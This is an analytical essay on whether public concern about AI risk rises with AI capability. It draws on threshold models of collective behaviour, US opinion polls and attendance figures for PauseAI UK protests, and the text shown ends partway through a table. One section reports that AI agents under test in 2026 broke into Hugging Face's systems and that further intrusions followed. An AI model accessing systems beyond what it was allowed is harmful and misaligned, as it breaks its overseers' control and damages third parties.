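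Grace thinks people usually escape danger without an alarm. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few brave people warn others early and accept the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to speak up. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. An alarm, if it helps at all, may help by giving cautious people something objective to point to when others laugh at them. Grace admits that the ordinary process isn't obviously adequate for AI, and she doesn't claim to know whether an alarm will come.

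The combined equation can include the effect of other people's calm. Suppose a completely unconcerned population would hold the line back by γ standard deviations. The influence term βx then becomes βx − γ(1 − x), or (β + γ)x − γ. Calm neighbours therefore have the same effect as raising everyone's concern threshold by γ and increasing β by γ, which delays concern and makes it more likely to arrive in a jump.

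For example, let σ = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2. Without the effect of other people's calm, influence would be too weak for a jump. With it, the total influence is 4, and the jump comes when the evidence is 0.37 standard deviations above the average threshold. Just before the jump, only about 17% of people are concerned, although 64% would be if each judged the evidence alone. The jump needs no special event, so Grace could be right that gradually accumulating evidence is enough. But the public would respond very late, which is Yudkowsky's main fear.

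Grace wrote before ChatGPT and described the AI available then as a "finicky and expensive bad writing generator". Jacob Coxon's warning and the wave of sign-ups that followed it fit her account of brave people speaking early better than they fit Yudkowsky's expectation that things would look the same until AGI. The wave may not lead to lasting concern, though, because concern falls back if a push doesn't bring it to the tipping point.

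### Randomness and friends

People in Granovetter's model join exactly when their threshold is reached. Macy and Evtushenko used computer simulations to test how much this exactness matters. They created 100 crowds of 100 people, drawing thresholds from his critical bell curve, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone joined in a quarter of the crowds, and the rest failed. The crowds had almost the same average threshold, so which ones succeeded depended on chance differences in the individual thresholds drawn.

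Next they made behaviour slightly random. In each round, the probability that a person with threshold T takes part when L% of the crowd took part in the previous round is

1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L))).

Somebody whose threshold has just been reached joins half the time, and somebody whose threshold is still 25 points away joins 0.7% of the time. People can also drop out. This randomness made the riots more predictable, and within 25 rounds practically every crowd was rioting in full. A gap in the thresholds stops a chain only until somebody joins before their threshold is reached, which is bound to happen eventually if enough people have enough chances.

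In groups of 1,000, everybody joined within ten rounds, but groups of ten were still unpredictable after 100 rounds. Macy and Evtushenko also simulated populations with too few willing starters, where riots reliably fail if thresholds are exact. Adding randomness let some of these riots start anyway, and it never stopped a riot that would otherwise have succeeded. They call this effect spontaneous instigation and suggest it as a possible explanation for surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

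The same small chance that each person acts at random brings out far more people in a country than in a crowd. If everybody in Britain were 25 points short of their threshold, a 0.7% chance of acting anyway would bring out more than 450,000 people in the first round, compared with the 300 who marched in February. A realistic chance would be far smaller, and a round in the simulations has no fixed length, so it could be a day or a decade. The result applies more naturally to a department or a company office, where one unexpected resignation is a noticeable share of the whole.

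People watch their friends and colleagues more closely than they watch the nation. Granovetter considers a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. The person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of them rioters, and counts each friend twice. This makes the count 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins even though less than half the crowd is rioting.

In Granovetter's simulations, friendships more often hindered a riot than helped it spread. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, a full riot depends on each person responding to exactly the right number of others, and giving some people more weight than others usually broke the sequence. In most versions, the most common result was a single rioter. Friendships had less effect on the crowd that was already stuck at one rioter, where the riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

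In the combined model, networks matter most while concern is rare, because a few worried people can strongly influence a small circle even when they have no measurable influence on a nation. In the earlier case of σ = 1 and β = 4, with the evidence at −2.2, a person with no worried friends has a 1.4% chance of being concerned. That chance rises to only 2.3% if one friend in twenty is worried, but to 42% if ten are. A single acquaintance in another circle can therefore spread news about AI without spreading much concern.

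Circles whose members mainly watch one another can therefore settle at different equilibria. At this level of evidence, 1.6% of students could be concerned at one college and 94% at another, even if both groups had read the same articles and started with the same thresholds. The national total could still rise smoothly if circles tipped one after another.

Testing any of this on real people is difficult. Granovetter describes David Dozier's study of 23 Korean villages, which used records of the month in which each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier measured a woman's social threshold by how many others had adopted before her. He used 18 villages to work out how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. Ordinary statistical methods predicted better than the threshold model when his equations explained less than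 half the variation in thresholds, but the threshold model did far better when they explained more than half. Many of its predictions in those cases were almost perfectly accurate.

Granovetter urges caution, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the women made their choices. The definition of a threshold also makes it hard to separate influence from evidence, because it assigns every woman a social threshold whether or not she paid attention to her neighbours. By the same method, the sixth person to open an umbrella in Weber's street would have a social threshold of five, even if they only felt the rain a little later.

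## Has concern about AI risen as AI has become more capable?

If more capable AI gives people enough evidence to reach their thresholds for concern, polls that repeat the same question should show concern rising as AI improves.

AI has improved a great deal. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. This time horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every six and a half months since 2019. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities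 Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Both measures have limits. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Epoch's scale has no natural unit, so a score of 160 doesn't mean that an AI is twice as capable as one that scores 80. Neither measure shows how dangerous AI is or how much of the progress the public has seen.

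Comparable data on opinion are scarcer. Our World in Data points out that most surveys about AI capture only a single moment. The Pew Research Center and the polling firm YouGov have repeated questions in the United States, which allows a test of the general model but not of Miller's forecast for Britain.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The wording has not changed since 2022, and the 2021 version differed only in describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by age. The table gives the percentage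 who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all the growth came in less than eight months. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey and GPT-4 the following March, so concern jumped while many Americans were trying a capable chatbot for the first time. They were also reading a great deal about AI, so the survey can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the publicity.

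On a bell curve, a rise from 38% to 52% is a shift of 0.36 standard deviations. The four age groups shifted by nearly the same amount, from 0.35 for the youngest to 0.40 for the two oldest. Of the American poll results, this one best fits the evidence-threshold model, which predicts equal shifts if the groups have different average thresholds but the same spread of thresholds and see the same evidence.

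For the next three years, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%. Meanwhile, METR's time horizon doubled between seven and eight times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. If every 6.1 doublings had moved the line by one standard deviation, as in an earlier example, more than 90% would have been more concerned than excited by 2026.

Pew asks people to compare their concern about AI with their excitement, so its results may hide some growth in concern. Someone who becomes both more worried and more excited can keep answering "equally". People may also have got used to AI, as Twitter users got used to unusual weather, or new models may have stopped attracting their attention. Any of these could explain the plateau, but the last two would also mean that capability can keep growing for years without adding to concern.

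Although the total was flat, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The line therefore moved forward by about a third of a standard deviation for the younger group and back by almost as much for the older one. As with the two American parties on climate change, fixed thresholds and shared evidence can't explain the fall.

Fear of job losses doesn't easily explain the difference. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, but it also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%.

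### Fear of extinction fell and came back

Miller's model concerns superhuman AI, which many people who dislike AI in daily life have never thought about. YouGov asks a more relevant question, which is how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The April 2023 answers come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov repeated the question that November. The late 2024 result comes from MarketingProfs, and the last two rows come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

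| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 19% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 18% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | – | 1,110 |
| June 2025 | 43% | 16% | 1,112 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 18% | 1,099 |

Concern fell by ten percentage points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the best score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 to 142. Concern was still only 37% in March 2025, but it had recovered most of the loss by June. Three years after the first survey, the share of Americans who feared extinction was unchanged, and the share who were very concerned hadn't grown.

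If the line had advanced at the steady 0.28 standard deviations a year used in the earlier illustrations, the concerned share would have risen from 46% to about 77% over those three years. Sampling error could hide an advance of perhaps a tenth of a standard deviation, but this advance would have been more than eight times as large.

The comparison has some weaknesses. YouGov recruits its respondents from people who volunteer for online surveys. In April 2023, according to YouGov, the extinction question was the last of three. In 2026 it came after dozens of others about AI, including some about deepfakes, surveillance and weapons that may have reminded people of reasons to worry. If so, the 2026 figure is too high for a fair comparison, and fear of extinction may have fallen slightly since 2023.

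On a broader YouGov question, the share who expected AI to affect society negatively did rise, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. But Gallup (2026), in its survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026. So whether opinion improved or worsened in 2025 depends on what pollsters asked.

### Other people's jobs

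Expectations about employment have followed AI progress more closely. Pew found that 71% of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. However, YouGov (2026) found no significant change in answers to a similar question between September 2025 and February 2026.

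Workers' fear for their own jobs has barely changed. YouGov found that in July 2023, 35% were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figure was 35% in March 2024, 34% that August, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. Workers' expectations for their industries changed more. In August 2024, 48% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry. This fell to 31% in June 2025 and rose to 41% the next spring, though AI capability did not fall and recover over that period.

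People generally worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, of whom 55% reported high concern about society and 35% about their own lives. While 43% were more worried about society than about themselves, 2.4% were more worried about themselves. Someone could therefore pass the threshold for believing that AI will cause mass unemployment but remain well below the threshold for personal alarm.

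This survey also shows roughly how concern was distributed at one moment. Participants rated 16 possible problems from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Three quarters had an average above 2, and the median person's average was 2.63, so the distribution leaned towards high concern. This is at most weak evidence against a bell curve, because a scale that stops at 4 can't separate very worried people from one another. The sample is also small and consists of people who sign up for online studies.

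### How much progress do people see?

One explanation for the plateau is that most people haven't noticed how fast AI is improving. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various tasks, and how it would compare in ten years. The table combines those who answered "somewhat better" and "much better".

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
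| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so a gap of two or three points means little. But for translation, software and research, the public apparently expects a decade of progress to make almost no difference. People are more optimistic about medicine and driving, though fewer than a third expect AI to be better than professionals at either by the mid-2030s. Similarly, Android Central (2025) reports a YouGov survey for Yahoo in which 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.

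This both weakens and supports Miller's forecast. METR's measurements have had little effect on public concern because very few people read them. But people who expect so little from AI will often be surprised if progress continues, and Carlsmith's argument suggests that these surprises should make them more concerned. Their concern could grow quickly once they see AI do things they had ruled out.

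If evidence causes concern, the people who have seen the most evidence should be the most concerned. Survey results on this are mixed. In the 16-problem study, self-rated knowledge of AI was almost unrelated to overall concern. But MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. The two results may be compatible, because the 16-problem study was smaller, measured many worries together, and included only ten self-described experts.

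People who use AI more tend to like it more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 54% of non-users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Enthusiasts are presumably more likely to use AI. But if using it also reassures people, each improvement in AI could bring in new users and reduce their concern. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024. This explanation fits young adults less well, because most of them use chatbots and their concern has grown faster than any other age group's.

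Some AI researchers, who see far more of the evidence than the public does, worried long before the systems were impressive. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, began warning about the long-term risk in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article about it with Max Tegmark and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Another prominent researcher, Andrew Ng, compared such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars. In 2016, a leading machine-learning conference hosted its first workshop on AI safety, which helped make the subject respectable.

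Russell and Ng both knew the state of the art but disagreed about where it was heading. In the model's terms, Russell had a very low threshold. But his concern came from an argument about machines that did not yet exist, which a researcher could accept without any new AI system appearing. The 2023 survey of researchers that Miller cites records their opinion at only one date, so it can't show whether progress in AI had changed it.

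### The intrusions of 2026

The events of July to September 2026 are a clearer test because the public evidence changed suddenly. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI companies disclosed further intrusions in the following weeks. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

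Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The survey provides a baseline because most of the second interviews took place before Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Between the two rounds, the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. Americans could therefore change their minds about an AI issue within four months, but their general view of AI stayed the same.

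Individual answers were less stable than the totals. The correlation between people's expectations in the spring and summer rounds was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people stayed in the same order from most to least pessimistic. In the evidence-threshold model, new evidence changes how many people are concerned but not their order, so the correlation should be close to 1. Careless choices between neighbouring answers probably explain some of the gap. The rest may come from thresholds that moved, or from people who saw different news.

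After the incidents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 45% in the spring, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI could *potentially threaten* survival, which is easier to accept. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March.

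If the summer's news had moved the line half a standard deviation for everyone, as the alarming week did in an earlier example, Quinnipiac's 53% should have risen to about 72%. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups, but that is less than a thousandth of Britain's population, too few for a national poll to detect. The news may have strongly affected people who were already close to joining while changing few other minds. Or people may find rogue agents alarming but irrelevant to their daily lives.

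Fear of extinction from AI seems to have grown among American liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The national figure was about the same in spring 2026 as in 2023, so much of the liberals' rise probably came after the spring, unless people in the political centre had become less worried by then. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious in mid-September.

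In October 2025, political views did not predict overall concern in the 16-problem survey, and AI had not been politicised "yet", according to its report. A political division like the one over climate change has since appeared, but not on every question. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13–15 September in which 17% on each political side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

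Comparing the year's polls with one another can give a misleading impression of rising concern, because they asked different questions. In late May and early June, 27% of voters in one poll thought extinction by AI likely. In Politico's September poll, 37% thought the risk at least significant. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from the following weeks in which 33% saw a high risk. The September polls alone range from 37% to 73%, depending on whether people had to call the risk significant or only say that it concerned them. That gap is larger than any change over time in Pew's or YouGov's series.

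The same ABC poll found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs. People may have been thinking of the summer's intrusions, but without June data on the same question, nobody can tell how many already held this view then.

### Why concern doesn't make AI a priority

People can believe that AI could end humanity without considering it a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

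Some of the difference may come from how easy it is to tell a pollster that one is worried. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI. The gap is small enough to be sampling error, but it suggests that many people are expressing a general unease and haven't thought separately about AI. Respondents may have been equally casual in the Yahoo survey, where most expected AI to destroy humanity one day and most also expected that it would never become more intelligent than people. Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people.

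The model can include weak and strong reactions by giving each its own threshold. The same evidence may take someone past the threshold for mild worry but not the one for believing in extinction, and leave them further still from making AI a priority. The table uses the polls to place each reaction on a bell curve, then moves the line forward by half a standard deviation for each.

| Reaction | Share in 2026 | Share after half a standard deviation more evidence |
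|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 71% |
| At least somewhat concerned about extinction | 45% | 65% |
| Thinks extinction likely | 27% | 46% |
| Ranks AI among top two issues | 6% | 15% |

The figures come from different pollsters and populations, so the right-hand column is only an illustration. It shows that stronger reactions should grow faster in percentage terms, with the smallest group more than doubling while the largest grows by about a third. Among the strong reactions in these polls, only YouGov's "very concerned" response has a record going back to 2023, and that group has not grown in this way.

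Making AI a priority also differs from worrying about it because issues compete for priority. AI enters a voter's top two only if at most one other issue matters more to them. A recession or a war can push it out even while the evidence of danger from AI is growing. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did. The threshold for making AI a priority therefore depends on other news, and could rise faster than the evidence of danger.

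Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, but that opinion can then change quickly. He compares this with abortion in the United States. Polls showed that Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but not how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make voters treat AI as important. This would fit a model in which evidence moves in jumps, but a steady trend in capability would then not reliably predict when the jump will come.

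In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without making AI a priority, so only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. Roughly 4% ranked AI in their top two without thinking it would probably cause extinction. Rounding could change these numbers slightly, but at least about half of the people who cared most about AI apparently cared for some other reason.

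Those voters would not exist if mounting evidence produced the same reactions in the same order in everyone, and if making AI a priority took more evidence than believing in extinction from AI. They may be worried about work, children or the environment. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects in September 2026, up from about half in 2025. People's worries also overlap. In the 16-problem survey, a general tendency to worry about AI accounted for about half the variation in answers, and differences in what people worried about accounted for the other half.

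## Does more concern produce a bigger movement?

On 29 October 1983, about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague against NATO's plan to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a small community near Amsterdam before and after the demonstration to learn why some sympathisers went and most stayed at home. Their 1987 paper, *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*, divides the process of joining the demonstration into four steps.

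| Step | Share of residents | Share of those who had taken the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the cause | 74% | – |
| Also heard an appeal to take part | 59% | 80% |
| Also wanted to go | 10% | 17% |
| Went | 4% | 40% |

The last figure is plausible for the country as a whole, because 550,000 people were just under 4% of the Dutch population. By far the biggest loss came at the third step, because most people who agreed with the peace movement and knew about its demonstration did not want to attend.

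The steps multiply:

marchers = population × share sympathetic × share reached × share motivated × share who go,

where each share counts only people who have passed the step before. Rising evidence in Miller's model increases the first share. The growth rate of the march is the sum of the growth rates of all the factors, so attendance can double while sympathy stays the same, as long as the later shares double between them. If everybody in the Dutch community had sympathised and nothing else had changed, 5.4% would have marched instead of 4%. Doubling the share of motivated people would have brought out 8%.

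Evidence may also affect the later steps. Klandermans and Oegema found that more strongly motivated people overcame bigger obstacles, and someone terrified of AI will presumably rearrange a weekend to march when someone mildly worried would not. If so, a march won't grow much unless concern deepens as well as spreads.

Miller hopes that a million Britons will one day march in Westminster. If about one sympathiser in 18 marched, as in the Netherlands, this would take some 18.5 million sympathisers, or 27% of the population. In American polls, a larger share than that is already at least somewhat worried about extinction from AI. If British opinion is similar, PauseAI UK is short of people who want to march and ways to reach them. The Dutch peace movement could rely on churches, trade unions and political parties, which had members in almost every town.

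The people who worry first may be unusually reluctant to march. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that protests stayed small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. This could make turnout grow much faster than concern. If one in 1,000 of the first 100,000 worried people marches, and one in 100 of the next 100,000 does, the number of worried people doubles while the march grows from 100 people to 1,100.

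Whether people join a march also depends on what its organisers ask for. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) explains that he joined the San Francisco march because he admired its single demand, that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. He would not have joined a march about AI being bad in general, even though his opinion of AI would have been the same.

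### Grievances and organisers

Many sociologists once explained movements by the strength of people's grievances. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald's *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977) instead assumes that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, so growth depends mainly on money, staff, time and access to existing organisations. It distinguishes a movement's adherents, who agree with its goals, from its constituents, who give it resources, and turning adherents into constituents takes work that someone has to fund.

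Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow tested a similar idea on American farm workers in *Insurgency of the Powerless* (1977). One union tried to organise them in the late 1940s and failed, while the United Farm Workers succeeded after 1965. Jenkins and Perrow found no great change in the workers' discontent between the two campaigns, but the later union had far more outside help, including from liberal groups and other unions that supported its boycotts.

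The main reply is that some grievances arrive suddenly. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the surrounding communities, where few people had opposed nuclear power before the accident. Protest groups formed there within weeks, although local resources had not multiplied. Walsh called the accident a suddenly imposed grievance, but he also found that the new groups relied on existing people and organisations. Organising may therefore matter more than a slow build-up of discontent, but a shock can still matter a great deal.

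Miller's account of PauseAI UK agrees with McCarthy and Zald more than his bell curve suggests. Until about mid-2025, he ran the chapter largely by himself, and its biggest protest drew fewer than 50 people. He then began spending most of his time on it, Matilda da Rui joined as deputy director, and volunteers started local groups. The group now costs about £100,000 a year. Miller puts the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world at about 20% with its present staff and funding, and at about 50% with ten staff. AI progress is the same in both estimates, so by his reckoning the extra staff would more than double the chance.

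PauseAI, the international organisation, lists among its achievements a grant of free Google advertising worth $10,000 a month and more than €40,000 in small grants to projects. Advertising can recruit people who are already worried, so membership can grow without any rise in concern.

Established networks can produce a crowd even faster. Transformer reports that Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. The group focuses on harms that AI already causes and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. About three months after it began, it brought roughly half of the people to the biggest AI protest held in Britain until then. Public concern can hardly have changed enough in three months to explain this, but Lurken already knew many people who go on marches.

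### A few people who do most of the work

Concern could still make a movement grow by producing a few extremely committed people. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell worked out when such a group is enough in a series of papers in the 1980s and in their book *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). In their account, people differ widely in interest and resources, and the critical mass is the small set of people who contribute enough to get something done or to get others started. Unlike people with social thresholds, these others don't need to copy anybody. They join because earlier contributions have changed what their own will achieve.

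How much each new contributor adds depends on the task. Suppose that taking part takes each person 10 units of effort, and that n contributors produce a result worth 100√n to each of them. The first contributor adds 100, the 25th adds 10.1 and the 26th only 9.9, so 25 people do all the work. Writing briefings for members of parliament is probably like this, because the first good briefing is much more useful than the fortieth.

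Now suppose the result is worth n²/100, as it might be for a march that newspapers ignore until it is large. The tenth marcher adds 0.19, far less than the cost of coming, which is 10. The 500th adds 9.99 and the 501st adds 10.01, so people with an average interest have no reason to come until 500 others have, after which they all do. To come before then, the tenth marcher would have to care about fifty times as much as the average person, and the first 1,000 times as much, unless an organisation lowers the cost of attending.

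A larger concerned population helps with this because it is more likely to contain people who care that much and have time to spare. Miller says PauseAI UK has about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who will fairly reliably turn up when asked. One of his two scenarios for success would use 10,000 volunteers as a lobby instead of a crowd. Twenty in each constituency would write to their MP and attend meetings together, although 20 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies would be 13,000. If these numbers doubled every seven months, the 100 reliable volunteers would become 10,000 in just under four years, and the core of 20 in a little over five.

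### Do the protests double every seven months?

Miller's evidence that the movement is growing exponentially is a chart of attendance at his group's protests. The main counts are these:

| Protest | People |
|---|---|
| May 2023, Google DeepMind | 2 |
| November 2023 | about 20 |
| May 2024, science ministry | about 20 |
| February 2025 | below the trend |
| June 2025, Google DeepMind | between 40 and 75 |
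| February 2026, King's Cross | about 300, with Pull the Plug |

Miller gave Foot the first figure from memory, and the third is the estimate in ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A reader of Miller's June post took the November 2023 figure from the chart. The same reader gave two figures for the June 2025 protest, 40 and about 75, and Transformer reported a few dozen protesters there.

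Estimates of attendance differ even for the largest protest. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people took part. Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, and a volunteer in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled marching with thousands. Miller explained that he counts the most people present at one time, and that this march was the first where he could never see everybody at once.

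Attendance grew from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026. That is almost four doublings in 27 months, or one every 6.9 months, which is nearly exactly Miller's figure. The reader objected that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had brought equal numbers of marchers, so only about 150 belonged in PauseAI's series. With 150 marchers, the doubling time is 9.3 months, and the sequence 20, 20, 40, 150 does not look clearly exponential.

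Miller accepted that the objections were basically valid and that 300 might overstate the trend. He thought 150 was slightly too low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than its partner and many people had come for both. He still thought protests were growing at an accelerating rate.

The choice of starting point matters as much as the choice between 150 and 300:

| Starting count | Doubling time if 300 marched in February 2026 | Doubling time if 150 did |
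|---|---|---|
| 2 people, May 2023 | 4.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 20 people, November 2023 | 6.9 months | 9.3 months |
| 20 people, May 2024 | 5.5 months | 7.4 months |
| 40 people, June 2025 | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 75 people, June 2025 | 4 months | 8 months |

Five, seven or nine months would each be a reasonable summary of this table. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four counts from November 2023 onwards, using 40 for June 2025, gives 7.4 months with the full crowd and 9.6 months with half of it. Both fits leave out February 2025, which would make the fit worse.

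Sign-ups avoid some of these problems, and Miller pointed out that they show a similar trend. More than 100 people signed up with PauseAI for the June 2025 protest and 227 for the February march, a doubling about every seven months. About three quarters of those who signed up for the June protest came. At the same rate, 170 would have come in February, a little above the reader's 150, as Miller thought. But two points can't establish a trend, and the February sign-ups were not independent of the partnership either. PauseAI's registration page advertised the march as the first by a coalition of AI activist groups, and PauseAI predicted there that it would be the largest protest of its kind. By 5 February, 92 people had registered, so more than half of the 227 signed up in the last three weeks, when both groups were promoting the march.

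If Miller means that the percentage growth rate is rising, attendance fits neither exponential growth nor a bell curve of thresholds with steadily rising evidence. The acceleration could be due to evidence rising faster, people influencing one another, or a director who had begun spending most of their time on protests.

Attendance has also grown more slowly than AI capability, at least on the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the time horizon of the leading models doubled between seven and eight times, while attendance at the marches doubled about four times, or three without Pull the Plug. "Commensurate" growth could still mean that the number of protesters doubles once for about every two doublings in capability, but nobody can test that unless Miller says so in advance.

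### From 300 to a million

If the seven-month doubling trend is right and continues, growing from 300 marchers to a million would take 11.7 doublings, or almost seven years, so the movement would reach a million at the end of 2032. If it started from 150 and doubled every 9.3 months, it would get there three years later. If willingness to march follows a bell curve and evidence rises steadily, growth would slow along the way, and reaching a million would take about nine years even from the more favourable starting point.

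These dates are a problem for a group that expects superhuman AI soon. The reader who questioned the series took February 2029 as a possible date for AI that outperforms top human experts, and calculated that about 10,000 people would be marching by then. Miller's scenario relies on a serious AI catastrophe to raise that number a hundredfold, to a million. The catastrophe would have to move the line on the bell curve by about 1.4 standard deviations, nearly three times the shift used earlier to illustrate a week of alarming news.

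The reader put the chance of the whole scenario at about 0.5% by multiplying a 50% chance that the trend holds, a 10% chance of a big enough warning and a 10% chance that the government acts in response to the protest. Miller objected to the multiplication because a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe that has frightened millions of people. He put the chance of the warning at 30% and called the chance of action after it "fairly high". If that means 50%, the same multiplication gives 7.5%. Neither had data for any of the three numbers.

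Miller is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which he told Transformer changed the public's mind very quickly. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, 20 years after the campaigners founded their committee in 1787, so seven years would be fast by comparison.

### Marches since February

In June, Miller hoped that within about six months he could hold a protest at least twice as large as the February march. The summer's intrusions and Jacob Coxon's warning brought the campaign tens of thousands of sign-ups. PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September, but Foot doesn't say how many people attended.

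A larger march followed on Saturday 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anews and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both reported hundreds of people. The latter quotes three marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, who all feared human extinction. The 33-year-old said his fears sounded like science fiction, but many experts shared them. A Russian article, Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, cites an estimate by the news agency TASS that about 1,000 people, most of them young, demonstrated outside Downing Street for an AI pause. The article gives no date or organiser, so it may describe this march, the September protest or another event.

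"Hundreds" could mean almost any rate of growth. The table works out the doubling time since February for several possible crowds.

| People at the November march | Doubling time from 300 | Doubling time from 150 |
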